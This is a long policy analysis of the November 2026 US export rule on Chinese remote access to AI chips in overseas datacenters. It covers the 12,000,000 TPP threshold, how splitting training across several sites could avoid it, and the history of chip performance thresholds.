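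A provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses more easily than it can find out what the customer uses it for. It can see how many chips are in use, for how long, and how much power they draw. Thousands of chips running at full capacity for weeks are probably training a model, but the provider can't tell from this whether the model will write advertisements or help design weapons. Cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although Tan says they could. A customer that leases whole servers and installs its own software can encrypt its data, so the provider sees even less. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that restrictions on particular uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, would require some way to verify what the chips are doing. It treats verifying the amount of computing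 power sold as a separate problem, which is much easier because the provider already has to know that amount.

A provider can refuse a customer only if it knows who the customer is. Tan lists several ways to hide a customer's identity: a shell company can sign the contract, a virtual private network can disguise where a login comes from, and a lab can spread its work over several providers so that each sees only a small customer. AI agents could make logins reveal even less. An agent on a server in Singapore could start training jobs, fix errors and save the results for a lab in Shanghai, and the provider would see only a Singaporean customer using valid keys.

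The source of a customer's money is harder to disguise. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 2,400 H100s cost about $3.5 million a month. A shell company with no business of its own has to get that money from someone else, and a provider about to commit thousands of chips to it for several years (five to seven in the contracts Tan describes) has its own reasons to ask who. Identity checks should therefore work best on large, long rentals and worst on short rentals of a few thousand chips.

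Controlling remote use also depends on the provider's willingness to act. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and server facility operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A company headquartered in China can't lawfully receive the restricted chips there without a license, but it might operate a datacenter that houses chips owned by someone else. The United States would then rely on a Chinese operator to report or disconnect a Chinese customer.

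### What location still controls

Location gives the United States leverage over activities that need chips every day. ByteDance has to keep its chips running to answer its users, so losing a cluster in Johor would hurt it immediately, even if it kept copies of all its models. The same is true of a lab that runs thousands of experiments to develop its next model. Tan warns that the United States can use this leverage only once, because cutting off access would push China to build its own chips faster and could provoke retaliation. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defense industry needs. The threat of a cutoff is strongest where American courts and officials have the most power, which is a reason to prefer that Chinese companies rent chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia, although BIS currently has little authority over rentals in Virginia.

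Location also affects which government can seize the chips. In an emergency, the Chinese government could take over every AI chip in China, whoever owned it, and assign it to the military. It couldn't do that with chips in Malaysia, although the Malaysian government could.

Military use in a crisis is the clearest case for keeping chips out of a country. Tan says that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need chips nearby. An army would also be unwise to put its secret plans on a foreign company's servers, or to rely on undersea cables that an enemy could cut. But the army could use a model that a civilian lab had trained abroad before the crisis. Two servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to hold the 790-gigabyte model from Kuala Lumpur. Keeping chips out of China would limit how many copies the army could run at once, and so how much work they could do,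 but it would not make the model less capable.

A location-based control is a poor way to prevent a lab from training a model remotely. The lab needs the chips for only a few weeks or months, and can keep the trained model afterward. To stop the training, someone would have to refuse the contract or interrupt the run early, which requires knowing who the customer is and how much computing power it is using in total.

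## How does the November 2026 rule control datacenters that serve restricted customers?

BIS's interim final rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, makes a chip license depend on who a datacenter's customers are and how much computing power they get. The rule does not treat remote access itself as an export.

### Why renting was not an export

BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 depended on what a cloud provider gives its customer. The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and a provider that sells computing time doesn't send any of these. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS similarly held that an American company could let foreigners use a program on its server as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive any code, license key or controlled technology. A lab in Shanghai that trains a model on H100s in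 Malaysia gets back only the results of its own calculations, so on this reasoning nobody has exported a chip to it.

The Remote Access Security Act would change the law to let BIS regulate remote access, as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November. BIS would still have to decide which customers and chips needed a license. In practice, the bill would matter most for datacenters in the United States, which BIS can't regulate through chip licenses.

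Under the November rule, a provider still doesn't need a license to sell computing time to a Chinese company, but it may need one for the chips that do the computing. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but doesn't entirely overturn it.

### Which customers count

BIS identifies restricted customers with a headquarters test, which a company meets if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, is in a restricted country. BIS already used this test for chip sales, to stop Chinese companies from importing chips through foreign subsidiaries. For example, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore needs a license to buy H100s for a datacenter in Johor, but before November 2026 it could rent H100s in another company's datacenter without one.

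For a while it was unclear whether the test applied even to sales. Morrison Foerster notes that after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies didn't know whether the rule's restatements of older guidance were still valid. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers needed a license to supply chips such as NVIDIA's Blackwells to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever that company was located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have been able to buy Blackwells without licenses for 18 months, and that Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. The November rule describes the headquarters test as an existing requirement, which fits the officials' view, but BIS would have had little reason to describe it differently.

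The test gives odd results in some cases. A lab that Chinese founders run from Singapore is not a restricted customer if none of its parent companies has its headquarters in China. A German carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai might be one, because the subsidiary's own headquarters are arguably there. BIS also expects datacenters and exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in restricted countries, so a minority shareholder in Beijing would be a reason to ask more questions, even if it didn't make the customer restricted.

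### What section 744.24 requires

The new control on datacenters is section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows they will go into a datacenter that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted customers. The section covers the chips in entry 3A090, the computers in 4A090, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

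In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. The control also covers indirect access. Suppose a Singaporean reseller leases 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian datacenter and sublets them to a lab in Shanghai. The datacenter's only customer is Singaporean, but the computing power goes to a restricted customer. Anyone who sends more chips to that datacenter while knowing about the sublease needs a license.

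The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the control to datacenters "wherever located" if they serve customers from countries under US arms embargoes. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes it as a restriction on datacenters in those countries. The Japanese provider that rents 15,000 chips to Tencent would need a license to add more chips for that contract, although Japan is a close American ally. Because section 744.24 is an end-use control, it should also apply to G42 and the other buyers in the UAE that no longer need a license to import chips.

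The United States is the largest exception to "wherever located." Installing chips there involves no export, so an American provider can put NVIDIA's newest chips in Virginia and rent any number of them to ByteDance. According to the Center for Technology and Statecraft, about 13 percent of China's remote access runs through American datacenters. The rule does not restrict this access and may increase it, since the United States is now the easiest place for a provider to serve a Chinese customer.

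If a contract exceeds the threshold, BIS will review the license application case by case and could approve it with conditions, such as a limit on the number of chips. An exporter that applies to ship Blackwells to Shanghai, by contrast, still faces a presumption of denial. As BIS said when it announced the rule, the change brings the protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments, but a Chinese company still has a better chance of renting a Blackwell than of buying one.

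### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

The threshold converts into H100s as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a datacenter could provide restricted customers with 94 servers but not 95. Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. NVIDIA's GB300, the model that the Commerce Department approved for the Gulf in 2025, can perform about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second:

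15,000 × 4 = 60,000

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

That is less than three racks of 72.

| Chip | TPP | Chips that add up to 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Any chip at the January 2026 ceiling for China | 21,000 | 571 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

The ceiling in the second row comes from the January 2026 policy on sales to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, that policy put into effect President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales in return for a 25 percent fee. The reported cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese customer is about a hundred times the number at which a datacenter in Malaysia or Japan needs a license to rent them out. Both figures are part of licensing systems, and BIS could in principle approve 75,000 rented chips too, so the new threshold may be less strict than the comparison suggests.

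The known rentals are well above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia would total about 83 million if they were B200s, nearly seven times the threshold. The four engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur rented about 2,400 chips, which would be roughly three times the threshold if they were H100s.

A customer can still do a good deal with 757 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, so:

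2,800,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about 154 days

A lab that stayed just under the threshold could have trained a model like V3 in five months. That is slow for a company racing to release a model, and the largest models of 2026 need far more computing power. The threshold is low enough to interfere with most serious training, but it doesn't affect ordinary companies that rent a few dozen chips.

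BIS also wants to limit how much Chinese companies can run advanced models, but the threshold is looser for this purpose than it looks. The 395-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's illustration fits on two eight-chip servers, so 94 servers could run 47 copies of it, each answering many users at once. That wouldn't be enough for ByteDance's apps, but it might be plenty for a small team writing malicious software.

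The threshold applies only to the computing power that goes to restricted customers. A provider with 50,000 H100s in Frankfurt doesn't need a license under section 744.24 if it rents only 500 of them to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to those customers combined, so ten Chinese start-ups with 100 chips each would exceed it. It also covers "linked data centers", facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. An operator can't get under the limit by putting 400 H100s in each of two buildings that work as one, but this doesn't apply to unconnected sites.

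### Chips that are already abroad

BIS covered chips that providers had already installed by treating a new use of them as an in-country transfer. A license requirement for new shipments would have left those chips out.

Suppose a company near Kuala Lumpur bought 5,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a firm in Shanghai. The chips would stay in the same racks with the same owner, but the contract would change their end use to one that section 744.24 covers, so the company would need a license before starting the service. A later buyer of the datacenter would need one too, because the requirement applies to whoever makes the transfer, including an owner or operator that had no part in the original export.

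The rule cleverly uses a law about goods to regulate a service. As a result, a foreign company can violate American law by signing a contract with another foreign company about equipment that neither of them moves. American officials may have trouble finding out about the contract, and more trouble punishing a company with no business in the United States. Their main threat is to withhold the company's next delivery of chips.

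Section 744.24 also removes a common exemption for foreign products. The EAR generally don't apply to a product made abroad if American parts make up only a small share of its value, often up to 25 percent. Under Section 744.24, if a Taiwanese company builds a server around controlled American chips, anyone who knows that the server is bound for a covered datacenter needs a license, however small the chips' share of the price. This probably makes little difference for most AI servers, since the chips account for much of the cost, but it prevents disputes about larger systems in which the chips are one component among many.

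Datacenters that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so an operator could miss the deadline because officials were slow. The stated consequence is that it would "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to keep expanding, but much less so to one that has decided to leave the business.

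A shorter grace period of 30 days covers some shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

### Why TikTok's recommendations are exempt

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS reasons that online shops and social media companies use them for purposes that don't pose the same threat to national security.

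The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommending videos. It also keeps the rule from interfering with shopping sites that Chinese companies run for customers worldwide. But a recommender system can run on the same H100s that train a language model. If ByteDance rented 5,000 chips in Johor to recommend videos and then used them at night to train a chatbot, the provider would see the same customer using the same chips. It might notice a change in the chips' power use or in how they exchanged data, but a customer that installs its own software could make even those changes ambiguous.

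So the exemption makes a rule about quantity depend on purpose too. A provider would be safest keeping separate machines for recommendations and limiting what else can run on them. Otherwise it has to rely on what the customer tells it.

### Five countries

The rule's second new control depends entirely on location. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

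There is no equivalent of the 12,000,000 threshold, so a university in Singapore that wants a single H100 needs its supplier to get a license, even if no Chinese company will ever use the chip. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

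The two controls therefore have quite different results for the same chips. The table covers work other than recommender systems, in a datacenter with no other restricted customers.

| Datacenter | License under section 744.24 | License under the five-country control |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian bank installs 100 H100s near Kuala Lumpur for its own use | No | Yes |
| A Malaysian provider installs 500 H100s there and rents them to a firm in Shanghai | No | Yes |
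| An American provider installs 5,000 H100s in Johor and rents them to that firm | Yes | No, if the exporter reports |
| A Japanese provider installs 5,000 H100s near Osaka and rents them to that firm | Yes | No |
| An American provider installs 5,000 H100s in Virginia and rents them to that firm | No | No |

The third case resembles Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor. BIS trusts an American company not to let the chips be diverted to China, but the company could still lawfully rent them to a Chinese customer. The bank has no Chinese customers, so BIS instead wants to know that it is a real bank and will keep the chips.

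Separate controls for smuggling and renting make sense, but Section 744.24 has an important advantage over the five-country control because nobody can avoid it by moving the chips. If the Shanghai firm's provider moves from Johor to Osaka, it needs the same license. Under the five-country control, a smuggler who finds Malaysia too difficult can try a country that isn't on the list until the Secretary of Commerce adds it. For example, C4ADS found restricted chips passing through India, which is not one of the five, on their way to China.

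### The dispute over past rentals

BIS issued the 132-page document, which also contains the foundry changes and the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, without asking for comments first. Johnson notes that it relied on its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, which would leave BIS about four weeks to change the threshold in response before existing datacenters must hold licenses. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Stan quotes, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The officials who decide on licenses will therefore have to interpret limits that other people drafted, which makes detailed comments more useful than usual.

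The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier datacenters that gave Chinese companies remote access. The government can penalize a company years after a violation. If renting out that access was always unlawful, an operator that now applies for a license to continue may be giving the government evidence against itself.

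BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions give the operators a good defense, and Wiley agrees that the controls did not bar such rentals before the new rule. It would also be strange for BIS to create a license requirement, with 90 days to comply, for something that already needed a license.

That defense doesn't cover every past deal. In May 2025 BIS warned that sellers could need a license for chips if they knew that a cloud provider would use them to train models for Chinese companies, and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could reasonably pursue deals like these, as well as deals in which a buyer got chips by lying about its plans. But treating ordinary commercial rentals the same way would punish companies for following BIS's own advice.

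### How the affected countries responded

Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in datacenter investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 18, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply. He was also asking Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved datacenter projects once the US had officially told Malaysia what the rule required (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). The next day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for more guidance and support for companies.

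The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, took a harder line two weeks later. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. The five-country control does nearly the opposite, since American companies are the ones BIS exempts. Anwar's position is understandable as a matter of sovereignty, because a Malaysian or Japanese investor in Johor has not agreed to live under American law. But the United States controls the supply of the chips and can apply its license requirement without Malaysia's agreement, though Malaysia can refuse to help enforce it.

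Singapore was more conciliatory. In a statement on November 16, its government called the country a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies that used their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The government was also discussing the details of the measure with American authorities, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026).

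On December 1, Johari said that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced NVIDIA chips. Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper customer records (CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)). The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he told parliament his government needed the records to prevent illegal reexports to China.

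BIS will soon have much of this information for new shipments, because license applications will list the non-American buyers and exporters will report their sales to American ones. These records won't cover the companies that imported chips before November 2026, or every customer who rents chips. NVIDIA and the server makers could help identify the earlier importers.

BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The United States would have trouble justifying those penalties against Malaysia for failing to police chip importers if US officials knew the importers' names and had declined to share them.

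## Is a single datacenter the right unit to count?

Section 744.24 applies once a datacenter supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted customers, so a provider has a reason to split a large contract between several sites. Whether that works depends on where BIS draws the boundary of a datacenter and how much a customer loses when its chips are spread across sites. BIS faced a similar problem in October 2022, when it restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers and had to define a supercomputer.

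### Measuring a supercomputer by its volume

BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second. An H100 can perform 67 trillion at 64 bits, so:

100,000 ÷ 67 ≈ 1,493 H100s

Without the volume limit, the definition could have covered connected computers scattered across a country. According to a note to the definition, 41,600 cubic feet corresponds to 6,400 square feet of racks 6.5 feet tall, and the space can include adjacent floors and the gaps between racks. This limit is generous, since 1,493 H100s need only about 47 racks at four servers each, which would fill about an eighth of the space.

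But an operator with a big enough building could avoid the definition by spreading the chips out. Read literally, it wouldn't count 8,000 H100s wired together as a supercomputer if every space of 41,600 cubic feet held fewer than 1,493 of them. Spreading them out that far would take about 34,000 square feet, roughly the size of a supermarket.

Companies wanted to know what made a group of processors a single system. One asked BIS whether the "closely coupled" processors in another note all had to depend on each other, and whether the type of connection mattered. BIS replied in 2023 that the term meant thousands of processor cores in one location, working in parallel over a high-speed connection, and that computers connected over the internet across long distances didn't count. It also said the note only described a typical supercomputer and added no requirements.

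Another company pointed out that a Chinese operator could quietly upgrade a computer past the threshold after the exporter had checked it, and asked for a list of known supercomputers. BIS said it would keep adding supercomputer operators to its blacklist, the Entity List, but that exporters didn't need a signed statement from every computer user in China. Similarly, a provider that rents out chips can quietly cross the November 2026 threshold by adding a customer.

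### Why training usually stays in one building

Developers speed up training by running several copies of a model at once. Each copy reads different text and calculates how its parameters should change. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, called gradients, and all apply the same average, so they stay identical. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that this exchange happens at every step and can take longer than the calculations if the developers aren't careful. The chips that share a single copy also have to communicate, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says chips exchange updates several times per second.

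Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what the exchanges would involve for a model like DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per parameter, counting both sending and receiving, each exchange comes to:

2 × 671 billion × 32 ≈ 43 trillion bits

At a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Companies have much better connections. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives speeds of over 400 gigabits per second for networks inside datacenters, compared with less than 10 for training across local or long-distance networks. The table applies the same calculation to those speeds.

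| Connection | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 60 megabits per second | 8 days | 5,000 years |
| 10 gigabits per second | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| 400 gigabits per second | 107 seconds | 292 days |
| 128 links of 400 gigabits per second, sharing the load | 0.8 seconds | 2 days |

The last row is the closest to a real datacenter, where each chip can have its own link and carry a small part of the model. With the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, each update takes about 20 seconds of calculation. A 0.8-second exchange would hardly slow training, but a 72-minute one would leave the chips idle more than 99 percent of the time.

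A company can also pay for faster connections between sites. WhiteFibre connects two datacenters 83 kilometers apart with 12 strands of leased optical fiber and sells them as one cluster (Lagonsin 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Epoch AI's map of large datacenters would normally count them as two, since its usual limit for counting sites as one datacenter is 10 kilometers. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several datacenters. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, although it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

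### Training with fewer exchanges

A lab that can't lease its own fiber can make its chips communicate less. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for up to 500 steps. The sites then share the changes to their copies, average them and resume training from the same updated model. This cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500, and the researchers found only a small loss in performance.

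Later methods also shrink the message. A site can round each number to a few bits and send only the largest changes, keeping the rest to add to a later message. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares how much bandwidth between datacenters is needed to keep chips busy 90 percent of the time while training a five-billion-parameter model. If each step takes one second, ordinary training needs 183 gigabits per second and the new method needs 3. Rounding the numbers to four bits reduces that to 0.75 gigabits per second.

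The copies diverge between exchanges, so they learn less from the same amount of computing. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight with DiLoCo has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held for other numbers of sites, three sites would need about 1.24 times as much computing as a single site to get the same result, and 10,000 sites would need about six times as much.

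### How big are the runs so far?

As of March 2026, the largest published training run over the internet was *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with enough chips could join, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. The chips computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results.

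| Run | Parameters | Sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Calculating 82% of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test (2026) | 12 billion | 4 regions of the United States | Quality matched training at one site |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at a time | Calculating 94.5% of the time |

The Decoupled DiLoCo result comes from a summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives connection speeds of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

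Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. Covenant-72B's score is a good result for its training method, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet in 2025, scored 24.2 percent, while guessing would give about 25 percent.

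Covenant-72B was also a small run by the standards of the November rule. Twenty participants with the expected minimum of eight B200s each would have had an aggregate TPP of about 5.8 million, less than half the threshold. One datacenter could have supplied that much computing power to a Chinese lab without needing a license under section 744.24.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest ordinary runs. The computing used in internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this growth could last three to six years, but it doesn't expect internet runs to catch up this decade. It thinks the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times bigger, and that their main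 problem will be finding enough chips rather than moving data between them.

This is less reassuring for export controls than it sounds. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteers who pool their computers over the internet from big companies that train across their own clusters. A Chinese company that rents thousands of chips at each of several sites is much more like the big companies, because it already has the chips and the published methods seem good enough to connect them.

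### Running a model is easier to split

A company can run a trained model at many sites with almost no communication between them, because each site loads its own copy and answers its own users. A site with 700 H100s could run 43 copies of the 395-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's illustration, with each copy using two servers. Three such sites could run 129 copies and do nearly as much work as a single site with 2,100 chips.

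Some training is also easy to split. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developers use the scores to adjust the model. Writing the attempts can take most of the computing, and the machines doing this can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI describes a 2025 run, INTELLECT-2, that used more than 800 machines over the internet to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines writing the attempts used four times as much computing power as those adjusting the model.

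*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests regulating chips based on the difference between running AI models and training them. Inspectors could let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The chips could then send text to users but not gradients to another site.

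However, newer training methods leave only a small gap between the bandwidth needed for training and the bandwidth needed to send a model's text to users. With the compression used in the Covenant run, an update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, which a site could send in 20 minutes at an average of 13 megabits per second. If the 128 chips produced 100,000 tokens per second at four bytes each, sending the text would take about 3 megabits per second. Inspectors would have to set the limit between those figures, and a busier service would need more bandwidth for its text.

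### Three sites with 700 H100s each

Suppose that a lab in Shanghai rents 700 H100s at each of three datacenters, near Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok and Osaka, and that none of the sites has other restricted customers:

700 × 15,832 ≈ 11.1 million TPP at each site

3 × 11.1 million ≈ 33 million TPP in total

Each site is below the 12,000,000 threshold, but together they are at nearly three times that amount. The lab could use them to train a model like V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours. If each site trains for 30 steps between exchanges and compresses its updates as much as the Covenant run did, it has to send about 18 gigabytes to each of the others every ten minutes. At 10 gigabits per second that takes about 30 seconds in all, or 5 percent extra. Adding Epoch AI's penalty for three sites gives:

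2,800,000 ÷ 2,100 × 1.05 × 1.24 ≈ 1,740 hours, or about 72 days

A single site just under the threshold would need 154 days, so splitting the work would more than halve the time. The estimate is rough because it assumes the lab is as efficient as DeepSeek and that the compression works on a model nine times as large as Covenant-72B. But the lab could lose a good deal more efficiency and still finish sooner than it would at a single site.

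BIS anticipated this and applied the threshold to "linked data centers" as well as single ones. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share work and data over a network closely enough to act as one facility. That is a better test than volume or distance, and it would easily cover WhiteFibre's two sites if they were outside the United States.

If one company owns the three sites and its software assigns the lab's work among them, the sites are almost certainly linked. The case is harder if the lab rents at only one site and other Chinese customers rent at the other two. Cloud companies routinely balance work and back up data between sites, so the whole network might count as linked, and its restricted customers would together exceed the threshold. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they supply to restricted customers from the rest.

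Now suppose that three unrelated companies own the sites, and that the lab connects them with its own training software. The datacenters share resources and copy data as far as the lab is concerned, but their owners may never have heard of each other. To show that one of them needed a license for its chips, an official would have to prove that:

- the three sites supplied more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted customers at the same time, even if the lab signed the contracts through shell companies
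- the sites were networked and worked as a unified whole, and the lab wasn't simply using each for a different project
- whoever sent the chips, or changed their use, knew this at the time.

The network traffic might help with the second point, because a provider can see that a customer sends 18 gigabytes to the same two places every ten minutes, even if encryption hides the contents. But backups can also follow a regular schedule, and the lab could send the data through a relay in a fourth country.

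Knowledge would be harder to prove, although the Bureau of Industry and Security requires datacenters and exporters to investigate their customers carefully. If the lab asked for exactly 700 chips and a permanent connection to Osaka, the provider near Kuala Lumpur should ask why. But it has no right to see its competitors' contracts, and an honest provider could easily conclude that it was renting out only 11.1 million TPP.

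### Counting the provider, the customer or the training run

BIS could use a unit other than the datacenter. The table compares the largest total, in millions of TPP, under each unit in three versions of the example. Every site supplies 700 H100s to restricted customers.

| What BIS counts | One provider, one lab | Three providers, one lab | One provider, three unrelated labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each datacenter | 11 | 11 | 11 |
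| Linked datacenters | 33 | 33 if officials can prove the link, otherwise 11 | 33 if the provider's sites are linked, otherwise 11 |
| Each provider | 33 | 11 | 33 |
| Each customer | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Each contract | 33 if the lab signs only one | 11 | 11 |
| Each training run | 33 | 33 | 11 |

Counting by provider is easy because a company knows what it sells. BIS also counted by company in the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the share of a firm's computing power abroad. The cap, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, included the chips of all the firm's parents and subsidiaries. But a limit on each provider's sales to restricted customers would be unfair to big providers. One with 50 small Chinese customers could exceed the limit, while a lab could stay under it by using three small providers.

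A limit on each contract would be the easiest to check but also the easiest to avoid, because the lab could sign ten contracts instead of one. Under Morrison Foerster's reading, the current rule doesn't have this problem because it counts all of a site's restricted customers together.

The training run is the closest of these units to what BIS worries about when a Chinese lab builds a new model. Limits on training runs usually count the total number of operations, so they also cover a lab that uses a few chips for a long time, which a TPP threshold does not cover. But they miss the use of finished models for cyberattacks or weapons design, and officials would have trouble checking compliance. Scher and Thiergart propose that datacenters keep a register of what their chips do and that inspectors rerun some of the work elsewhere to check it. The inspectors would need access to the customer's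 programs and a site that everyone trusted to run them. Scher and Thiergart think this verification would be difficult and that improvements in distributed training will make it harder.

They recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret datacenters, partly because many sites can act as one datacenter and partly because few companies make the chips. With tracking, BIS would know where the 2,100 H100s were, but not that the same lab was renting all of them.

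The customer seems the best unit for the limit, because the lab's total computing power is what matters, wherever the lab gets it. No provider can calculate that total alone, but BIS could if every provider reported what it supplied to each restricted customer, including amounts below 12,000,000 TPP, and named the customer's ultimate parent. The lab could still use a shell company in Singapore to avoid appearing in the reports, but it would have to deceive all three providers, because a single report identifying the lab would give BIS a reason to ask the others.

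## How do performance thresholds work, and can chips be designed around them?

Counting computing power by customer would make BIS rely on what datacenter operators report. A control based only on performance would avoid that, because officials could judge a chip from its specifications before it shipped. BIS has used performance thresholds since October 2022, and NVIDIA has repeatedly designed chips that fall just under them.

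### Slower links

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The 600 figure included traffic in both directions but not traffic to the chip's working memory, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the rule was based on the assumption that AI depends both on fast chips and on connecting many of them.

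NVIDIA's A100, its main datacenter chip at the time, only just met both conditions. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it could perform 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second:

624 × 8 = 4,992

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so NVIDIA slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the chip in China as the A800. It then made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that both were basically the same chips as the originals. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI.

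The H800 matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic but had slower links between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and arranged the work so that the slower links barely slowed training. BIS had restricted link speed, the property that engineers could most easily work around with software. CSIS adds that manufacturers could also easily evade the limit by selling chips with adjustable link speeds and letting buyers raise them later.

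### Why BIS added performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes BIS as believing that the redesigned chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new thresholds used TPP and performance density, and BIS repeated them in January 2025. A chip falls under entry 3A090 if it fits any row of this table, unless it qualifies for the exemption for weaker chips that aren't for datacenters.

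| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

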